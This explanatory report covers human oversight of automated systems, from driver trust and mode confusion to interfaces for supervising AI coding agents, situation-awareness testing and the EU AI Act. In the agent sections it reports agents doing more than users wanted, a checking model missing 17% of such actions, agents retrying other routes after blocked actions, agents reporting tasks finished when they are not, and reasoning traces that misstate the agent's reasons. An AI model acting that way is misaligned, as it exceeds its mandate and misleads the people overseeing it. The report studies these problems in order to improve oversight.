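Some experiments with cars have used introductions written to raise or lower drivers' trust. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study of a Level 3 car by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018). Drivers who had read the trust-promoting introduction looked away from the road more and were less likely to step in when the car's behaviour was questionable. In an emergency they took over more slowly and were more likely to crash. The trust-lowering introduction made drivers safer, but it may not have improved their calibration, because people who distrust every system will also do well in a situation that calls for caution. To test calibration, the researchers would also have had to count how often each group took over when the car was coping well.

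In another simulator study that Singer and Jenness summarise, overpromising eventually reduced trust. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people a description of adaptive cruise control that either was accurate, left out potential problems or included problems that did not exist. Participants then made three drives over six weeks. Those who had read about non-existent problems trusted the system least at first, but their trust grew. Those who had not been told about real problems began with high trust and ended with the lowest. Exaggerated probabilities could also reduce trust over time.

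In that study, people's beliefs about what the system could do became more accurate with experience, whereas several false beliefs became more common among the Cadillac drivers. Presumably the simulator drives exposed the system's limits and the highway drive did not. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 people drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust settled after about five drives, or 3.5 hours. They tended to forget limits that they had learned about in training but never experienced.

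### Early errors and early successes

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures can also affect how much they rely on it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had people use a video recognition tool to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Some began with rules the tool handled well, others with rules it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, though they ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated the tool.

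Neither order produced well-calibrated trust. Seeing failures early led to better decisions in that task because people could check the videos themselves. If a system outperforms its users, the same distrust would make their decisions worse.

First impressions affect experts and novices differently. In a 2020 experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan, people reviewed the output of an image classifier whose overall accuracy was constant but whose errors came either early or late. Early errors lowered the trust of people who knew the subject, and their trust stayed lower. When correct outputs came first, these experts adjusted their trust as they saw how the classifier performed. Novices relied on it too much because they didn't know enough to recognise its errors, so early errors were unlikely to lower their trust.

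A demonstration can also create a first impression. Some of Singer and Jenness's participants learned about the system from a researcher who drove them along a motorway while the system worked as intended. They found this more useful than a booklet or a video. But during their own drive they kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% in the booklet group and 49% in the video group. They were also the least likely to respond within four seconds when the system unexpectedly handed back control. A demonstration that included a handoff might have prepared them better, though the experiment did not test this.

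### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied how to set expectations before someone first uses a system. Their assistant looked for meeting requests in emails and was 50% accurate. They tested two versions, one designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid missing requests. People considered the second version more accurate and were more willing to accept it, although both had the same overall accuracy. This is probably because users can dismiss a wrong suggestion at a glance but have to find a missed request themselves.

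The researchers also tried an accuracy indicator, an explanation, with examples, of how the assistant decides, and a slider that let users choose how readily the assistant suggested meetings. These techniques prepared people for mistakes and made them more willing to accept the assistant. Acceptance matters to a company that wants people to keep using its product, but it doesn't show that users caught more errors.

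The three techniques also give users different kinds of information. An accuracy figure applies equally to every email, while examples can show which phrases the assistant tends to miss, such as "are you around on Thursday?", so that users know which emails to read themselves.

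## What should a person supervising an AI agent on a computer be shown?

The meeting assistant only made suggestions, so its mistakes had no effect until a user accepted them. An AI agent also acts, because it is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, open web pages, edit files and send messages. Given a goal such as "fix this bug" or "tidy this folder", it plans some steps, carries them out and uses each result to choose the next one. The user needs to know what the agent may do without permission, what it has already changed and which of those changes they can still undo.

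### Where users can mistake the mode

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes, which differ in who checks an action before it happens.

| Mode | What the agent may do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Read files and propose steps, but change nothing | Judge the plan |
| Ask each time (the default) | Run a command or change a file after the user approves | Judge each request |
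| Auto | Act without asking, unless a second AI model judges the action dangerous and blocks it | Review the work, and step in if the agent gets stuck |
| Skip permissions | Act with no approval and no check | Limit the possible damage beforehand, and review the work |

Users turn on the last mode with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions", which warns them of the risk. The name "auto" gives no such warning, although Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test with 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, the checking model let 17% through.

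Even a user who sees the correct mode label may not know what the agent will do. Claude Code lets users add rules that always allow certain commands, and many users add very broad ones to save clicks in the ask-each-time mode. If a developer allowed all commands three weeks ago and has since forgotten, the agent could delete a directory without asking while the label still reads "ask each time". For a colleague who never added the rule, the same label means that the agent will ask first. Andre and Degani found the same ambiguity in cruise control, where it came from the stored speed rather than a forgotten rule. A display could avoid this ambiguity by listing the exceptions beside the mode.

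An agent's silence can also mislead the user. In auto mode, when the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so a user who waits to be asked could miss as many as 19 blocked attempts.

A similar problem would arise if a service switched to a different model without being asked, perhaps because the usual one was overloaded. The permission mode would stay the same, but the new model might interpret "clean up" more broadly or make different mistakes. This would be an uncommanded mode change, and a new model name in small print would be as easy to miss as a new label in a cockpit. The display should mark the switch and record when it happened, so the user knows which model did which work.

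### Why approval requests lose their force

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval requests. Anthropic says that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests may deserve approval and the rate doesn't show whether users catch the harmful ones.

There are still good reasons to expect users to approve requests carelessly. The requests look alike, nearly all of them are harmless and the same button dismisses every one, so people can habituate to them as they do to a chime that sounds at every mode change. Careful review also takes time. If one request in 100 is harmful and each takes 15 seconds to judge, the user spends an average of 25 minutes for every harmful action they find.

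Asking less often would help. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can review and reverse such edits later. An interface could instead ask only about actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the interface would ask about eight actions in every 1,000. But Claude judged each action in isolation, and a reversible change can do a lot of harm before anyone notices it.

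### What users do while the agent works

People let Claude Code act alone more often as they gain experience with it. According to Anthropic, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

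Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. They let about 91% of turns run without interruption. People who reach 750 sessions are also heavy users, who may have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

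Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue by themselves in 7%. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

Interviews suggest that programmers do little live monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of software agents, held in July and August 2025. Most of them never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Two said that correcting an agent halfway was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop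 it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers put more effort into reviewing the finished work. Some read every changed line, while others accepted code because it passed its tests. When the agent fixed one thing, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because developers gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

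For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers' framework has seven stages, including a waiting stage separate from monitoring and reviewing. It builds on an older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, which has no waiting stage. An interface for agents therefore has to work for someone who has turned to another task and comes back later.

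Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. A user can watch the screen during a short turn, but few people will watch for 45 minutes.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving reasons and predictions while people and agents are planning, and only brief cues while the agent carries out the plan. It also advises against mixing levels of detail in one message. "Moving invoice 14", "next, sort the invoices by year" and "make the folder easier to search" describe an action, a short-term plan and a goal, so they belong in different places. The proposal draws on research with robots and cars. Li and colleagues did not test it in an experiment, but it fits how the programmers worked, who spent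 time on the plan and then only glanced at the run.

An agent's questions can draw the user's attention back to the task at a useful moment. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so users can't assume the work is going well just because the agent hasn't asked a question.

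### Why a reasoning trace is weak evidence

Many agents display a reasoning trace, the text that the model writes while working out what to do. The model generates this text in the same way as its other text, so the trace may not accurately record the agent's thinking. The model can give a plausible reason that had little influence on its action, or leave out a reason that did influence it.

One of the developers interviewed estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said its confident tone made those cases impossible to spot. Several others treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, although agents can depart from their plans.

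In auto mode, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the checking model sees, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve a dangerous action. The checker did worse on the test actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools. The extra length could explain part of the drop, and people may react differently, but a persuasive explanation could mislead any reviewer.

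A trace can still help users spot a misunderstanding. If it contains "the user only wants the PDF files", they can compare that with their request. They also need to check the files, because a sensible trace doesn't prove that the agent did the work correctly.

### Reviewing the steps after the task

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display for people who return once the agent has finished. The software turned the record of the task into a graph, with a box for each step and lines showing where its data went. Users could open a box to see that step's inputs and outputs.

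Twenty regular users of AI agents each reviewed two or three tasks and judged whether the agent had completed each one successfully. In some sessions they saw only the final output and the chat, which listed the completed steps, and in others they also saw the graph. The agent had failed every task, because the researchers had chosen only tasks with an error in either the prompt or the agent's work.

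| Error | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent treated a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt sent relevant and irrelevant articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt left out one of three book lists | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent added customer reviews that were already in the table | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
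| All sessions | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape, such as when a missing book list showed up as a missing branch. It helped less with the fictional place, because the agent had followed the right steps but misjudged what it read.

Looking at the graph was not enough by itself. People who checked only the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. They were often wrong because they checked that there were enough entries without reading them. People who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely to make such comparisons, so comparing sources may not explain all of the difference. An interface could make comparison easier by placing each part of the request beside the result meant to satisfy it.

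Every task contained an error, so a user who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, and the study can't show whether the graph also leads people to reject good work. People understood the process better with the graph, answering 82% of questions about the agent's steps correctly, compared with 57% without it. General suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

### Showing verified changes

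Agents sometimes report that they have finished a task before they have. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that compares the user's request with the current state of their applications. It lists what should change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. For example, if someone postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team should change, but a flight booking should not. The task counts as complete only after a separate check of new screenshots confirms the result.

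In an automated test, TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents. A lead of three tasks could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the better ordinary agent. Its agent and checker also used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so both could misread a screen in the same way. A "verified" label therefore needs a short note on what the system checked and how.

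The researchers then had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface, and replayed recorded work so that the agent behaved the same way in both.

| Measure | Chat | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Feeling able to correct and redirect it (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.56 |
| Average confidence when answering questions about the task's state | 71% | 70% |
| All answers to a set of questions correct | 9 of 20 | 12 of 21 |
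| People who used a command to undo the agent's work | 2 of 37 | 11 of 37 |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

The first two differences are statistically significant. People trusted the agent more with TaskVM although the agent worked no better, so their higher trust is not evidence of better calibration. They may have been less overconfident about the state of the task, but there are too few answers to tell.

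The experiment can't settle whether TaskVM's display helps people intervene successfully. The two interfaces had equal numbers of successful interventions, so TaskVM seems to have given people more sense of control without more actual control. But no participant succeeded with both interfaces, and 36 of the 37 succeeded with exactly one. That pattern is almost impossible by chance, so the assignment of tasks or the scoring probably determined much of the outcome. Yang and colleagues attribute the outcome to how individuals intervened, which doesn't explain why nobody succeeded twice.

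### A screen for tidying a shared folder

Suppose a small charity asks an agent to sort a shared folder of 640 files by year and remove duplicates, but to leave the contracts alone. A hypothetical screen for this job could show five things. No experiment has tested all five together, so the last column gives the research behind each one.

| Element | Text on the screen | Where the support comes from |
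|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Moves files without asking. Asks before deleting." | Cars: descriptive names and reminders helped people understand their role |
| Permitted scope | "May change: Reports, Photos. Must not change: Contracts." | Agents: Yang and colleagues displayed protected items, but tested them only as part of the whole interface |
| Next irreversible step | "Permanently delete 38 duplicates. Waiting for your approval." | Agents: TaskVM labels such steps, again tested only as part of the whole. Cockpits: strong signals work best when they are rare |
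| Doubtful assumption | "Treated two budget files as duplicates, but one sheet differs." | Chatbots: hedges helped when they marked the right claims, but not when they followed the model's own uncertainty |
| Verified changes | "Agent reports 212 files moved. Separate count found 211." | Agents: TaskVM checks results separately, and Wu and colleagues found that people who compared sources judged the work better |

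The missing file is a photo that had the same name as another. When the agent moved both into the same year's folder, the second replaced the first. Every command succeeded, so the agent reported 212 moves. It gave no warning because it had not recognised that the replacement was irreversible. The loss was visible only in a count of the files before and after the move.

For the duplicates, the agent asks once instead of 38 times. A user who approves a long list in one click may miss a mistake, so the interface puts the doubtful pair of budget files at the top and lets the user remove it. The button reads "Delete 38 files", which is harder to press without thinking than "Yes". If the user has left the screen, the interface sends a notification for this step but not for routine moves.

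The approval window might also offer "always allow deletions". A user who clicks it just to get through one request has changed the mode, perhaps without realising. The first line should then change to "Deletes without asking", with a brief flash and a button to undo the change. The idea that a flash helps comes from cockpits, and its value here is an assumption.

Moving a file is easier to reverse than deleting it, but a colleague's saved link may stop working in the meantime. Yang and colleagues call an action compensatable if people can make up for its effects without fully undoing them, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken message. The screen could show an option to move the file back and notify the colleague.

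The separate count can't show whether the files are in the right folders. The agent may have sorted a 2019 report under 2024 because someone uploaded it that year. To catch this, the user has to open a few files and compare them with the request. Showing each file's date beside its new location can make this easier. The charity could also have the agent put duplicates in a bin that keeps them for 30 days, so that the user could reverse the deletions and the agent would not need to ask for approval.

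## How is such an interface designed and tested?

The charity's screen borrows ideas from cockpits, cars and chatbots. A design team needs a more systematic way to choose what goes on a screen, and then has to find out whether operators notice it and use it well. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* describes a method called situation awareness-oriented design, which starts from the decisions operators make, not from the data the system happens to produce. It has four steps:

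1. Analysts interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal involves and what they would ideally want to know for each decision. Asking what should be on the screen works less well, because people tend to describe the screen they already have.
2. The analysts sort the answers into the three levels of awareness: what the operator has to perceive, understand and predict.
3. Designers group the information by goal and show its meaning directly where they can, so that operators don't have to work it out.
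4. Researchers test operators' awareness in a simulation, and the designers change whatever people missed or misunderstood.

The method depends heavily on the interviews. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, warns that the instructions for this kind of analysis are largely conceptual and sometimes ambiguous. Two teams studying the same job could therefore produce different lists.

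### A radiologist who accepts or overrules a finding

In this invented example, an AI system examines chest scans for small growths called nodules and labels each one "suspicious" or "harmless". Radiologists say in the interviews that they want to find cancers early without sending healthy people for risky tests. Among other things, they decide whether to accept each nodule's label.

| Level | About the patient | About the system |
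|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Where the nodule is, its size and shape, and whether there are earlier scans | Its label, and whether it used the earlier scans |
| Understand | Whether the nodule has grown, and whether it could be a scar or a blood vessel | How often it is right about similar nodules, and whether it was tested on patients like this one |
| Predict | What a delay or a biopsy would mean for this patient | What the software will do once the radiologist accepts the label |

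Radiologists can judge the shape from the scan and the risk of a biopsy from the patient's record, so the AI display doesn't have to repeat these. That leaves a short list:

- an outline around the nodule, which the radiologist can hide to see the tissue underneath
- the same nodule on the last scan, with the text "grown by 3 mm since March"
- the label and its record: "Suspicious. Right in about 7 of 10 similar cases"
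- a warning that appears only when it applies, such as "Not tested on patients who have had lung surgery"
- a status line: "Compared with the March scan" or "No earlier scan used"
- a button that reads "Accept and alert the patient's doctor"

The list leaves out the system's overall accuracy, which can't help with a particular nodule.

A radiologist can't tell from "7 of 10" why the system is unsure. The National Academies describe a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next and about whether the chosen action will work. These call for different responses. If the patient moved and blurred the image, the radiologist can order another scan. If the image is sharp but the nodule looks odd, a second opinion would be more useful. A short reason beside a low score, such as "image blurred", would help the radiologist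 choose what to do.

None of these elements helps with a nodule that the system has missed. Whether the rest of the scan is clear is a separate decision that needs its own analysis. Radiologists could read the scan before they see the system's marks, which would take longer but give them a chance to find what it missed.

### Lessons from a Tesla and a BMW

*Supporting Human-AI Teams* applies the method to automated driving in a Tesla. For a study published in 2017, Endsley had driven a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences and awareness. According to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, her most frequent problem was mode confusion. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever. Several times the car sped up when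 she meant to change lanes, and she had to intervene.

Designers could easily miss this problem if they only listed what drivers need to know, because its cause was the position of a lever. They also have to analyse what operators do with the controls. Endsley was only one driver, and an expert on awareness, so we can't tell from her diary how common such mistakes are. But van der Ploeg and colleagues cite two later road studies in which other Tesla drivers were also wrong about the active mode. In one of them, drivers often learned of their mistake from the researchers or the car's behaviour, not from the display.

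With TNO's own method, analysts look for such problems before ordinary drivers use the car. They read the manual and draw every mode and every change between modes. For each message, they ask whether the car might fail to send it and whether the driver might miss or misunderstand it. They ask the same questions about the driver's inputs to the car. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a general hazard analysis method for a similar purpose and applies it to the Boeing 777's autopilot.

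The TNO team then drove a BMW 740d with modes up to Level 3 near Düsseldorf and found three problems:

- From the manual, the team expected the hands-off Level 2 mode to switch on automatically. In fact, it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. The car's message said that drivers could keep their hands in a comfortable position near the wheel, but did not directly tell them to let go.
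- Level 3 had been active for only a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car told the driver to take over, with no advance warning. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car ignored it because he was touching the wheel too lightly. UN rules require the driver to hold the wheel in this case, but the car could have told him so.
- Before some roadworks, the car displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon" with no countdown. The driver took it for an early reminder. He was watching the road and responded quickly when the alarm sounded, but someone reading a phone might have expected more time.

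These few incidents involved people who were looking for faults, so they can't show how often owners would have the same problems. But such problems take little effort to find, and correcting one sentence in the manual would have fixed the first.

### How well do awareness tests work?

In a SAGAT test of the radiology display, researchers would freeze the task and ask questions such as "Had the last nodule grown?" and "Whom will the software alert if you accept?" *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises asking only about things relevant to the operator's awareness, in clear questions whose answers are easy to mark right or wrong.

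*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT, which pauses the task to ask questions, with techniques that ask questions while the task continues. The analysis covered 243 studies and mainly compared sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM, the best-known real-time technique, and 73% for other real-time questions.

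SPAM also harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for this found any harm. SPAM scores partly reflect workload because the displays stay visible and operators can postpone a question until they are less busy.

The 94% deserves caution. It comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, and the figure across all 152 studies was 85.5%. Endsley developed SAGAT, and all the evidence for its validity in the 2026 review comes from her analyses, although these draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers. Sensitivity also doesn't account for false positives, so a measure that always found a difference would score 100%, even if some of the displays it compared were equally good. Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that SAGAT predicts it better.

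Self-ratings such as SART match measured awareness poorly, and people's performance can distort them. People may rate their awareness too high after doing well and too low after doing badly. In one study that asked factual questions and how sure people were of each answer, those with higher SART ratings were surer of their answers but got fewer right. When researchers also test awareness objectively, self-ratings can still reveal a dangerous combination of high confidence and low awareness.

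A good awareness score doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so researchers have to measure both.

### Why behaviour is a doubtful test of mode awareness

Researchers often infer mode awareness from what drivers do. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) explain why this is risky, using the example of a driver who answers a text message in a Level 2 car. The driver may be confused about the mode or deliberately breaking the rules, and the same is true of a driver who takes both hands off the wheel. Correct behaviour doesn't prove awareness either, because a confused driver may do the right thing by chance or because the interface nudges them into it.

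Using texting as a measure of mode confusion can be misleading. In a hypothetical sample of 100 drivers in a Level 2 car, 80 know the mode and 20 think they are in Level 3. Twelve drivers in each group send a text. A researcher who counts texting as mode confusion will report 24 confused drivers, close to the true number of 20. But 12 of those 24 know the mode, and the count misses eight confused drivers. A clearer mode label could help at most 12 of the drivers who text.

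Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe questionnaires on which drivers rate their understanding of the current mode, the clarity of the interface and their confidence in the system. TNO's *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs* (2023) presents a nine-item questionnaire on whether drivers find the car's information clear and unambiguous. Such questionnaires are useful for comparing designs, but a driver who confidently misreads the display may still give it the highest rating.

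Freezing the task also works for testing whether people know which mode a system is in. In *Who is driving?*, De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) set out to develop a measure of mode confusion for the Dutch government. They paused drives in a virtual reality simulator and asked participants about the current mode. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call the results promising. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures. For example, a researcher could ask drivers about the mode and record where they look and what they do.

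### Measuring whether people rely on the right outputs

An average score on a trust questionnaire can't show whether users' trust is calibrated to a system's accuracy, partly because nobody can say whether 5.5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a system that is correct 80% of the time.

Researchers can measure overreliance and underreliance on cases with known answers, and compare the final decisions operators make using the system with those the operators and the system each make alone. The table shows invented results for 200 nodules, of which the system labelled 160 correctly.

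| | Right labels accepted (of 160) | Wrong labels rejected (of 40) | Final decisions right (of 200) | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | – | – | 156 | – |
| System alone | – | – | 160 | – |
| Radiologists with the old display | 150 | 10 | 160 | 5.5 |
| Radiologists with the new display | 148 | 22 | 170 | 5.5 |

The old display helps the radiologists slightly, but the software alone would get just as many decisions right. With the new display, the radiologists do better than either they or the software do alone. The trust scores don't show this. Researchers should also separate the two kinds of wrong label, because accepting a wrong "harmless" can delay cancer treatment, while accepting a wrong "suspicious" usually leads to an unnecessary test.

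Scoring people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately can also show what a piece of information helps them do. In the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues with unmanned vehicles, showing the system's reasons increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, according to the National Academies. Then adding its uncertainty increased correct use by 2% and correct rejection by 14%. The uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad advice, which an overall accuracy score would not have shown.

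These tests need many wrong outputs. With the new display, radiologists accepted 18 of 40 wrong labels (45%), but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 380 wrong labels. A system that is right 95% of the time produces that many in about 7,600 ordinary cases, so researchers usually have to add errors. Participants then see more errors than they would at work, which may make them more careful.

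### Four tests before use

A display can work well on average and still fail in the rare situations where it matters most. The accidents and experiments in earlier sections suggest four tests, applied here to the radiology system. Nobody tells the participants beforehand what will go wrong.

| Test | What the researchers do | The display passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced mode change | The software stops using earlier scans, and only its normal status line shows this | Radiologists notice before they next rely on a comparison, and can say what has changed |
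| Confident wrong output | The software labels a known cancer "harmless" with high confidence | They catch the cancer at least as often as they do without the software |
| Limit reached without warning | The software gets a type of scan that it can't handle and doesn't recognise the problem | They do no worse than without the software |
| Weeks of smooth operation | Researchers run the first three tests on people who have used the software for weeks without seeing it fail | They do about as well as new users |

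The third test is hard to pass with a display alone. If radiologists fail it, the hospital may have to keep such scans away from the software.

The fourth test is the most expensive and probably the easiest to skip. Most of the experiments described in this report lasted minutes or hours, too short for people to become complacent as the Tempe operator apparently did. The test also requires separate groups, because someone who has just caught a planted error will look out for the next one. One group could meet its first error on day one and another after six weeks. In a working hospital, researchers could plant old scans with known outcomes among the new ones and reveal them before anything enters a patient's record.

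Small tests can also give false reassurance. If all 30 radiologists in a test notice the mode change, up to about 10% of radiologists in general could still miss it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that companies use to screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and many that are part of medical devices. Article 13 covers the information that a provider, usually the developer, must give to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to state, among other things:

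- the system's purpose and its tested level of accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks
- information that helps deployers interpret the output, where applicable
- the measures for human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable these people to:

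- understand its abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A 2026 amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed these duties, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products subject to EU safety law, which would normally include the radiology system.

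The two articles leave most design questions open, including whether to show confidence as a number or a word, how noticeable a mode change must be and how many wrong outputs an operator may accept. The wording on automation bias is especially weak, because people can know about the bias and still have it. A training slide that warns radiologists about overreliance might make them aware of it without helping them catch any more errors. A provider that wanted stronger evidence of effective oversight could run the four tests and give deployers the results with the instructions. Article 14 also lets the provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, so a hospital should find out which ones it will have to organise before it buys the system.

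The articles don't apply directly to most cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules. The Act requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write certain new rules for these vehicles. This could fill a gap for cars, since de Goede and colleagues write in their study's summary that type approval does not yet seriously consider how well the driver and the system interact.
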